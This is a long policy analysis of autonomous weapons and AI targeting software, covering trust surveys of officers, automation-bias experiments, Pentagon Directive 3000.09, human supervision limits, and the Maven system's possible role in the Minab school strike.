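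### LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small American munition designed to find and destroy tanks. Its laser radar mapped the ground in three dimensions, and software chose the target. Wasting one was less of a concern because the Air Force wanted an average production price of no more than $30,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Large modern missiles can cost over a million dollars.

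In its first armed flight, the LOCAAS munition distinguished a target from other objects on the ground and attacked it. Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reported that the Air Force still had questions about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting, which led planners to add a human operator. These doubts were reasonable, since one successful flight is little evidence of how often a weapon will fail. The next phase of the demonstration, worth $13 million over 30 months, was to end in late 2005 with the munition sending its laser images to a ground station before attacking a moving vehicle.

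LOCAAS is the clearest of these cases because the Air Force was otherwise keen on the weapon. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* described it as the service's top priority in armament development, but said its future might depend on putting a person in the loop. The reference page *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* explains that an attack with no option for an operator to intervene was undesirable in many tactical situations.

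The LOCAAS programme ended before the Air Force fielded anything. Distrust clearly changed the design, but it is less clear that it ended the programme. A two-way satellite link adds expense to a munition meant to be cheap, and it removes some of the benefit of a weapon that can find targets on its own. If those problems ended LOCAAS, distrust was at most an indirect cause.

### The SWORDS robots

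In 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, and a soldier controlled the vehicle and the gun from a terminal. People often cite SWORDS in debates about autonomous weapons, although it was not autonomous. Its history is still evidence of how an army reacts when a gun behaves unexpectedly.

Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground-force programmes, said that an armed robot's "gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Nobody was hurt and the robot fired no improper shots, but Fahey thought the incident might have set the programme back by 10 to 20 years, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters*. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, said in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq* that it knew of only three uncommanded movements, caused by a loose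 wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor. It also denied that the Army was withdrawing the robots.

Foster-Miller had an interest in making the faults sound minor, but its list is specific and plausible. All three are ordinary faults that an engineer can find and fix. If such faults made senior officers nervous, those officers should be more nervous about a learned system whose errors nobody can trace to a specific part.

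Officers kept the robots in fixed positions. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, complained about this to the magazine National Defense, asking "why not just put it on a tripod" if a mobile weapon can't move. Quinn also described a circular problem. The Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots, and couldn't until it had enough of them to train with. Caution can perpetuate itself this way, because troops who never use a system don't learn when they can rely on it.

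The Army had other reasons to lose interest. *Gun-toting robots* lists involuntary movement as only one of its concerns and notes that a child with a baseball bat could have defeated the machine. Strange Horizons, a magazine and a weaker source on procurement, put the price at $230,000 each, which is high for a machine gun behind sandbags.

StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) reports that the brigade commander who received the three robots asked for 20 more. No reports on the first three robots' performance had come out yet, so the request is not evidence that they worked well. But it is the opposite of what one would expect from the self-restraint argument, because the officer closest to the fighting wanted more of the robots while leaders further away held them back.

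### Caution about unpredictability, or loyalty to pilots?

Some apparent distrust of machines is loyalty to the people they would replace. In 2006 the Pentagon scrapped a joint programme for an uncrewed combat aircraft, while its budget was growing and thousands of drones were going to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy carried on alone, then scaled back its plans in 2011 and 2012 and ended up with a drone meant mainly to refuel crewed jets. *Army of None* attributes this to "intense cultural resistance" to giving combat jobs to uncrewed systems. Unpredictability can't have been the whole problem, since the Navy's experimental X-47B had landed on an aircraft carrier by itself.

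Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald's 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned* traces a century of decisions about whether to field uncrewed systems. According to Rhodes's review, they show that the culture of individual services was a greater barrier to these systems than arguments about what the systems could do. Hutto's review emphasises the beliefs of influential advocates and the wars that gave them an opportunity. Neither explanation depends on commanders weighing the risk that a weapon will behave erratically.

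Military culture does restrain the use of autonomous systems, but without regard to their reliability. It keeps a reliable drone from taking a fighter pilot's job but does nothing about an unreliable munition that no pilot sees as a rival. This restraint can also disappear. Scharre found little enthusiasm for combat drones in the Pentagon in 2018, yet by late 2023 the Air Force had a "Loyal Wingman" drone, which Lushenko (2023) listed among fully autonomous systems in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*.

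### What surveys of soldiers show

The best-known survey concerns drones with human pilots. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) report surveying about 450 American ground controllers and observers, who direct air strikes for troops in combat. They ran the survey in 2014 and early 2015, using "snowball" sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to others. When both the aircrew and the ground troops faced high risk, 63% preferred a crewed aircraft. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

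Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do a job, from trust, the willingness to use it for that job. A good test record for an autonomous weapon may therefore produce confidence without trust.

In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) blamed controllers' distrust of drones on unfamiliarity. Howard had been a controller in Iraq. They also noted that in Iraq and Afghanistan there was one documented case of a drone killing or injuring American troops by mistake, against dozens for crewed aircraft. The comparison is rough because there were more crewed aircraft, but it does not support the idea that controllers' distrust matched the actual danger.

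The data on familiarity are inconclusive. Controllers who had worked with drones more than average liked them slightly more, and the difference was larger among those who had more contact with drone crews, but both differences could easily have been chance (p = 0.31 and p = 0.11). Later events favour the critics. A reply in War on the Rocks cited the endless demand for armed drones during the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, when other aircraft were available. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (Foreign Affairs, 2018), Scharre also predicted that troops would learn to trust drones, partly because better sensors would widen the pilot's "soda straw" view of the ground.

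In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, reports an October 2023 experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its generals and admirals from these officers. Each officer read nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

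| Feature in the description | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Mixed human and machine control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Fewest friendly soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Most civilian casualties | 0.47 |

Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust, and combining it with strikes lowered it further. But on the original five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, trust fell from about 3.7 under mixed control to 3.4 under full autonomy, so on average the officers still leaned towards trusting fully autonomous systems. One officer wanted precision above 95% from any strike system without a human to hold accountable, which would still allow almost one error in 20.

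Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that its small sample, with nearly 100 usable responses, does not represent the US military. The article adds results from nearly 500 officer cadets whom Lushenko surveyed in November 2023. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems if these contributed most to the mission. If the cadets keep these attitudes as they rise through the ranks, senior officers will be less cautious in 20 years, though experience may change the cadets' minds.

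Samotin (2026) used a survey experiment to test whether soldiers tend to rely too much on decision-support software, comparing 236 West Point cadets with a demographically similar group. According to Defense One, one hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more willing to trust faulty advice. Samotin also considers the opposite mistake, because premature distrust can make accidents more likely. For example, a crew may lose its ship if it leaves a good missile defence switched off.

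### Soldiers' arguments from 2026

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos uses this mistake to argue against letting machines make such decisions.

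A human made the error in this example, and Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants such software to inform the decision and objects only to letting it decide. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace. But on a street in a war, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from context.

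The distinction between simple and cluttered surroundings is the strongest part of the essay, and it matches how navies have used automatic guns. Ramos also claims that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in close combat, whatever the data or computing power, which is much harder to defend. Many confident predictions about what software cannot do have proved wrong, and the practical question is whether it makes fewer bad mistakes than tired, frightened people. Horowitz thinks that if a weapon hits its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old, and a human remains responsible, the ethical case against it is not very persuasive.

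Ramos's account is more convincing on responsibility. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can say the same, but will find it harder to explain what went wrong. He may also reasonably be unwilling to answer for weapon behavior he could not have foreseen.

In January 2026, Lushenko called for more testing and experiments, and for doctrine that reflects what service members will trust. Other military writers are more impatient. The introduction to the March 2026 issue of Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal*, which is on autonomy, says that autonomous systems are not a future concept and that preparing for them is urgent.

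### Where the restraint weakens

Two equally frequent faults can produce very different amounts of distrust, because an army is more likely to notice the one that harms its own troops. If a drone attacks a friendly vehicle, the unit soon knows which vehicle it has lost and wants to know why. If the same drone destroys a civilian truck beyond radio range, the army may never inspect the wreck and may record the attack as a success.

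Indifference to civilians is probably not the main reason. In Lushenko's experiment, heavy civilian casualties reduced officers' trust more than anything else. But Lushenko told the officers how many civilians the technology would harm, and a commander in the field has no such figure. The anti-ship Tomahawk suggests that officers hold back when harm to outsiders is foreseeable and hard to hide, as the sinking of a neutral merchant ship would have been.

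Soldiers can use a weapon many times without seeing its rare failures, just as testers can. Defense One (2015) raised the possibility of an autonomous weapon that performs perfectly 99.99% of the time. A crew that used it 500 times would have about a 95% chance of never seeing it fail. If it failed ten times as often, the chance would still be about 61%. Most crews would come to trust either version and have little basis for telling them apart.

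The second step of the argument, that the people who decide also bear the consequences, often does not hold in a large organisation. Horowitz himself says that the procedures, training and incentives that apply to soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders. He worries more about poorly informed leaders who trust AI tools too much than about autonomous weapons. Soldiers may also have little say in what they receive. Hutto retells a scene from Schneider and Macdonald's book in which an exasperated Marine tells colleagues that their preferences don't matter, because "Unmanned is the future". Distrust does not always lead to refusal either, since officers can approve AI technologies "that they don't trust", in the words of the title of Lushenko's 2023 article.

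Familiarity with a technology can improve or impair people's judgment of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes "hype periods", in which people think a new technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", in which it works better than they think. With experience, people's opinions should eventually match how well the technology performs. Self-restraint is most useful early on, when systems are least reliable, but hype may also lead commanders to overlook that unreliability at this stage.

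Cheaper and reusable weapons weaken another reason for restraint. McGrath's worry about wasting missiles applies much less to a drone that can search an area, find nothing and fly home. *Army of None* noted that this could make commanders more willing to let weapons search widely. Each flight would pose the same risk to merchant ships, but there might be many more flights, which would raise the total risk.

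The level of danger most affects whether armed forces will accept an unpredictable weapon. The officers who would not have fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in a limited crisis might have fired it in an all-out war. In Ukraine, Russian jamming kept cutting the links to attack drones, and some Ukrainian weapons can now finish an attack by themselves if the link fails in the last kilometre. A unit facing such jamming may be better off with a drone that sometimes picks the wrong target than with one that usually crashes.

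Fear of a rival could have a similar effect before any fighting starts, and Scharre warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that it could lead states to cut corners on testing. Evidence on whether a rival's weapons change people's attitudes is mixed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported that Americans opposed developing AI weapons by 48% to 39%, but that opinion shifted when they were asked to suppose another country was building them. The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted a system about equally whether or not an adversary had it. Professional soldiers may be less influenced by a rival's weapons than the public is, although a classroom survey can't reproduce the pressure of war.

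Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate has a reason to accept a faster system even if it trusts that system less.

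## Limits on a weapon in use and the people who supervise it

Commanders who don't fully trust a weapon can still use it if they restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and how often. They can also assign someone to watch the weapon and stop it if necessary. Preset limits are more dependable because they work even if nobody notices that the weapon has made a mistake. A supervisor can catch mistakes that the limits allow, but only with enough time and independent information. A fast attack or a jammed radio may leave the supervisor with neither.

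### Narrowing what a weapon can do

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to operate within the time and area its commander intends. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the 2012 version limited only time, and concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could presumably intend a very large area and a very long time.

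Air-defence systems show how such limits work. According to Scharre, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot both have modes with different levels of autonomy. A simplified, hypothetical warship might have three:

| Mode | What the system does | What the crew does | If the software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and labels them | Chooses the target and fires | Nothing happens unless a sailor believes the label |
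| Consent | Chooses a target and prepares to fire | Approves each engagement | Nothing happens unless a sailor approves |
| Automatic | Chooses a target and fires | Can stop the engagement | The ship fires unless a sailor objects in time |

The crew can make the automatic mode safer without improving the software, by limiting where it can fire. Suppose 32 friendly aircraft are spread evenly within 20 nautical miles of the ship. If the crew allows automatic fire only within 5 nautical miles, the area shrinks by a factor of 16 and contains two of those aircraft on average. If the crew also limits automatic fire to the quarter of the sky from which they expect an attack, the average falls to half an aircraft. Real aircraft are not spread evenly, however, and friendly jets might return to the fleet from the same direction as the enemy's missiles.

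Limits on time work similarly. Using the automatic mode for ten minutes a day instead of all day cuts exposure by a factor of 144, though the number of friendly jets in the air may peak during those ten minutes.

A limit on target types can work without relying on the recognition software, which is the unpredictable part of the system. If a gun may fire only at objects that approach faster than 400 knots, it won't fire at a helicopter, however the software classifies it, because radar measures speed directly. The same limit also prevents the gun from firing at a slow attack drone.

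A cap on automatic engagements helps most against repeated mistakes. If the system switched to consent mode after two automatic engagements, a persistent fault would cause at most two wrong attacks before a person had to approve the next. But in a raid by eight missiles, the crew would have to approve the last six engagements.

Software cannot check much of what is covered by rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom a military may use force. A computer could use a map to enforce a ban on automatic fire near a civilian air route, but a person must interpret a rule that depends on whether an approaching pilot shows hostile intent.

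The Department of Defense also requires the heads of its combatant commands to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and training. This requirement should, for example, keep the truck-hunting drone out of fog if engineers have tested it only in clear air.

None of these limits helps with a mistake inside the permitted area and time. An enemy who learns the limits can also exploit them, for instance by attacking from outside the permitted sector.

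### What makes an abort useful

To be useful, a supervisor needs information, time, an understanding of the system and the authority to act, as well as a stop button.

A status display alone doesn't give the operator enough information, because a screen that reads "missile" shows only what the software has concluded, and the software may be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a person monitoring a system needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. On the ship, that signal might be a list of friendly flights or a radio reply from the approaching aircraft.

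Extra sources help only if their errors are independent. Ramos's sources all agreed before his platoon fired on its own men. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that people could oversee AI agents built on language models only through another AI tool, which would also have to interpret what was happening. That claim seems too strong where someone can watch the original video, but it becomes more plausible as the amount of material grows.

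Understanding a weapon system means knowing how it normally behaves and what mistakes it tends to make. An operator who has never seen an automated gun track a flock of birds may not recognise the mistake when it happens.

Authority includes both permission and the physical means to stop the weapon. A stop button is of little use in a ten-second engagement if the sailor has to find an officer before pressing it. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were in the same place as the weapon, where they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre notes that the 2023 version dropped this condition, so the supervisor of an exempt weapon may now depend on a network connection.

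Stopping also has to leave the system in a safe state. Unlike a gun that stops firing, a drone that stops its attack still has to go somewhere. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants heard an alarm, watched ten more seconds of video, and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash. The researchers designed it this way so that every participant would experience a failure, but a real operator could face a similar choice.

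### Forty-five seconds per decision

Suppose software sends one officer 80 recommendations an hour. The officer then has at most 45 seconds for each. If radio calls and reports take up a third of the hour, the limit falls to 30 seconds.

Suppose that a quick look takes 15 seconds and a proper check against a second source takes two minutes. In a full hour, the officer can properly check 22 recommendations and glance at the other 58. If the officer loses a third of the hour, the number of proper checks falls to 11. Two officers who share the work and have no other duties can properly check 56 of the 80, more than twice as many as one officer can, because each spends much less time on quick looks.

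These averages are also optimistic because recommendations tend to arrive in bunches. If 20 come in five minutes, one officer has 15 seconds for each. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that a person in this position may be present without really overseeing anything.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise predicts that people who must approve too many decisions will start to rubber-stamp them. It suggests that people approve the high-stakes decisions individually and monitor the rest. This is sensible if something can reliably identify the high-stakes cases. If the same software does the sorting, a school that it has mistaken for a warehouse will be classed as low-stakes, and nobody will review that decision individually.

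In a ten-second engagement, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 3 kilometres. If a sailor supervising the weapon needs three seconds to notice the alarm and read the screen, and two to react, five seconds remain for thinking. That may be enough to notice something obviously wrong, but probably not to call another ship or look up a flight plan. Most of the useful human judgment therefore comes earlier, when the captain decides whether to turn on the automatic mode and how far to restrict it.

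The people supervising some planned weapons would already be busy with other tasks. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who also supervise accompanying drones, and warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a list of targets might not notice that the AI had wrongly included a civilian aircraft.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

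*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

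People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

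Some of the advice was right, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so deferring to a well-tested adviser would have been reasonable. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often people defer too much.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured excessive deference more directly. In May 2025, they gave the same task to the 236 West Point cadets mentioned earlier and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

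When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians' rate barely differed between the two cases.

The cadets rejected about 11 of every 12 wrong recommendations, which is encouraging. But military training may not explain the difference between them and the civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and largely before chatbots became popular, and most of them were not American. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, under conditions very different from those of a night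 watch on a warship.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where people already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

The experiment's biggest limitation for supervision is that it couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Every participant who received advice was asked to reconsider, but a sailor watching an automatic gun has to decide without any such prompt that something is wrong.

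More reliable software could make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The system and its supervisor together can still let fewer errors through. Suppose one system is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases and its alert supervisor catches 80% of the errors, leaving 20. A better system is wrong in only 10 cases, and its bored supervisor catches 30%, leaving seven. The second arrangement is safer, even though its supervisor catches only three errors instead of 80.

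*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying result from two experiments in which participants distinguished enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. When a robot disagreed with them at random, participants reversed their identifications. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. The participants may have assumed that the robot had information they lacked, and soldiers would tend to assume the same about an official military system.

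### Advice under time pressure and fatigue

Recent experiments outside the military suggest that time pressure increases reliance on AI. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of faces matched, giving them 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look at each pair. Participants gave their own answer before seeing one from an automated system. They relied on the system more when they had less time.

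In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on assessing medical images, people relied more on an AI's advice under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. The increase was fairly small and the comparison included only 28 participants, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). People who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that the supervisor has checked the AI's advice.

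Relying more on a machine when time is short can be rational, because someone who has seen a face for two seconds has less evidence of their own and should give more weight to other evidence. But a supervisor is there to provide a separate judgment, and the less time they have, the more their judgment depends on the machine.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how fatigue affects people using software that points out possible undersea threats. The software did not improve participants' performance at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. This is troubling because a supervisor has to decide when to ask for a second opinion. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven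 Systems For The Military*, note that fatigue and overload also slow drone pilots' reactions and cause errors. This supports more rest and shorter watches, but people also use it to argue for more autonomy, since software doesn't tire.

Short experiments also can't show how habits develop over months of use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Military supervisors might likewise become less deferential to a system with experience, or more deferential if it rarely makes a visible mistake.

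### When the link fails

Armed forces most want autonomy when an enemy is jamming their radios, but jamming also prevents a remote supervisor from stopping a weapon. Every drone therefore needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones to hunt trucks, and jamming cuts off 60 of them. Operators had already given targets to 30 of those 60. In this example, every drone allowed to attack finds a truck. One in 100 attacks is wrong when an operator chose the target, and one in 20 is wrong when the drone chose it.

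| Rule after losing contact | Attacks | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | 40 | 0.4 |
| Attack only a truck that an operator has already selected | 70 | 0.7 |
| Search the permitted area and choose a truck | 100 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, the second rule is an attractive compromise because it adds 30 attacks without raising the error rate. The third adds another 30 but roughly triples the number of wrong attacks, and nobody can call off the extra ones. The Ukrainian drones that finish an attack alone in the last kilometre are closest to the second rule. A commander whose position is about to be overrun might still prefer the third.

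The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required something like the second rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If such a weapon lost contact, it could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this requirement. The omission probably matters less than it seems to, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review. But it is a pity to lose a rule specific enough for engineers to test directly.

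Jamming also affects which limits a commander can rely on. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, so it is probably the hardest to defeat. An area limit needs accurate navigation, which the enemy may also disrupt by jamming satellite signals. A remote abort needs a working link. If the link to an operator-supervised gun on an uncrewed boat is down, nobody can stop the gun, but it still counts as operator-supervised because the definition concerns how the weapon is designed.

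Tight preset limits make it easier for a moving target to escape. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour from the centre of a search area 4 kilometres across can leave it in three minutes. If the drone can't send a request for a larger area, the commander has to either set a generous limit at launch or accept a good chance of finding nothing.

### How far to trust supervision

The best argument for supervision is that people catch errors and can use information the software lacks. A sailor may remember that a friendly helicopter is due back, even if nobody entered the flight in the computer. The West Point results also suggest that at least some future officers don't simply accept an AI's output.

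But supervisors also stop engagements that should go ahead. Suppose a weapon makes 10 wrong attacks in 10,000, and its supervisor stops eight of them but also stops 2% of the correct ones. That prevents eight wrong attacks and about 200 correct ones. This is worthwhile for the truck-hunting drone, because an army can usually find another truck. It could be disastrous for a ship under attack, because each of the 200 might have been an attempt to intercept a missile. People can also override a correct machine and fire. Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS Vincennes did this when it shot down an airliner in 1988.

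Supervision is therefore most useful for slow attacks on targets that don't need to be hit immediately, and least useful against fast or massed missile attacks. Yet Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons from senior review largely for defence against such missile attacks, so the limits on targets and area justify that exemption more than the supervision does. The separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify because, as Scharre points out, it isn't restricted to local defence against fast or massed attacks.

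Armed forces could measure how much supervisors contribute by adding friendly aircraft to the simulated threats in an exercise without telling the crews. They would need to count how often crews stop the system from firing at the friendly aircraft, and how often they stop it from firing at the simulated threats. Such results would be more informative about supervision than another survey, but none appear to have been published for Aegis or Patriot.

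## General-purpose AI models and targeting software

Software can influence whom an army attacks without releasing a weapon. It can search satellite images for likely targets, rank them, suggest which aircraft should strike them, and draft the plan for a commander to sign. Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, so this decision-support software mostly falls outside it and needs no senior review, even if the officer who approves each target can barely check it. US defence and intelligence agencies have also used Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on that use, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon that the courts have not yet settled.

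### What the directive leaves out

The truck-hunting drone needs both senior reviews. Suppose the army instead runs the drone's recognition network on a server at headquarters. The server searches video from 20 unarmed drones and flags each suspected military truck for an officer. If the officer approves the target, a missile flies to its coordinates. The network still misclassifies the same civilian trucks as military, but nothing in this arrangement needs senior review, because the server isn't a weapon and the missile goes only where an officer has sent it.

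One reason for drawing the line here is that the officer provides a check that the drone lacks. Another is that three top officials could not review all the software that affects targeting, which includes weather forecasts, maps and lists of known bases. Rules still apply to the software's use. The law of war applies to the officer's decision, and the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days. It also rescinded the Biden administration's equivalent and its accompanying guidance, so how strict the rules are depends largely on the new policy.

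Still, the gap is hard to justify when the officer has no independent information. If the only evidence that an object is a truck is the network's label on a blurry image, the officer's approval adds little to what the drone would have done alone. It might be sensible to trigger a review when the person who approves a target can't check it against anything other than the software's output.

The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities. A model that planned and carried out an attack on a power grid would not need the senior review, even if the attack cut power to a hospital. This is a realistic possibility, because as of January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in offensive cyber operations.

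### Two ways to update the definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS propose counting some of this software as a weapon. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They point out that the existing definition already depends on what a system does, not what it consists of. If a program assigns targets to 200 drones and nobody approves the assignments, the program, not the drones, has selected the targets.

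Bondar and Mande want the military to own such software, build it quickly and start experimenting with it in exercises. They do not want to slow autonomy down, and argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They also want evaluators to study how the software behaves after each mission and where it fails.

Bondar and Mande's definition would leave most of today's gap in place. An officer at the hypothetical headquarters approves every truck as a target, so the server does not engage targets without human intervention and would still not require review. Elsewhere they write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That broader version would cover the server, and possibly a good deal of harmless software too. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two.

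Noah Tan argues in Just Security for a narrower update, in which the Pentagon would explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" has to be and decide where "agentic" AI belongs. An agentic system plans and carries out several steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time like an ordinary chatbot. Tan also warns that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected weapons and programs than in any single weapon, which would make definitions based on individual weapons harder to apply.

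Suppose an AI agent draws up a list of 40 vehicles and an officer approves the whole list with one click. If the list counts as a specific target group that an operator has selected, the drones that attack it are semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Limiting the size and age of a target group would prevent this without creating a new category of weapon. Tan's modest update might therefore change current practice more than the CSIS definition would, although it wouldn't help with software that proposes bad targets one at a time.

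### From sensor data to a decision in Maven

The best-known American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone video with software. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the system a programme of record, which gives it a more permanent place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. CSIS describes it as effectively the backbone of the effort to connect the military services' sensors and weapons.

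Public accounts of Maven describe roughly this sequence:

1. Images and reports from satellites, drones, radars and other sources arrive on a shared map.
2. Recognition software marks objects that might be of interest, such as vehicles or missile launchers.
3. An analyst compares a marked object with other intelligence, then discards it or nominates it as a target.
4. The software suggests which available aircraft or weapon could strike it.
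5. A commander or an officer with delegated authority approves or rejects the strike.
6. The order goes to the unit that will carry it out, and later images help analysts judge the result.

People make the decisions at the third and fifth steps, so Maven used this way is not an autonomous weapon. But the officer at the fifth step sees mainly what the earlier steps produced. If the software fails to mark a clinic next to a launcher, nothing prompts the officer to look for one.

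Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) gave rare figures on Maven's performance. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. One targeting officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The accuracy figures are now old, and the software has probably improved a lot. The approval rate may be the more lasting concern, since it leaves less than half as much time for each target. Better recognition software would produce more candidates and could shorten that time further.

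An officer can save time without checking less if software takes over clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems. The published figures don't show how much of the time saved comes from automating such work. Witnesses at a congressional event in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

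CSIS also says that Palantir built Maven to give an intelligence picture and support targeting, and that it does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. Software that did those things would be much closer to what Bondar and Mande want to call a weapon.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported that it killed well over 100 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that the strike relied on outdated intelligence that still treated the school as part of the base.

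The role of AI is much less certain. Critics alleged that targeting software had chosen the school, or that the pace of AI-assisted targeting had kept people from checking it. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven, with Claude built into it, to propose targets in the Iran campaign. The software may therefore have handled this target, but no public finding appears to establish that it proposed the school or that officers would have noticed the mistake without it.

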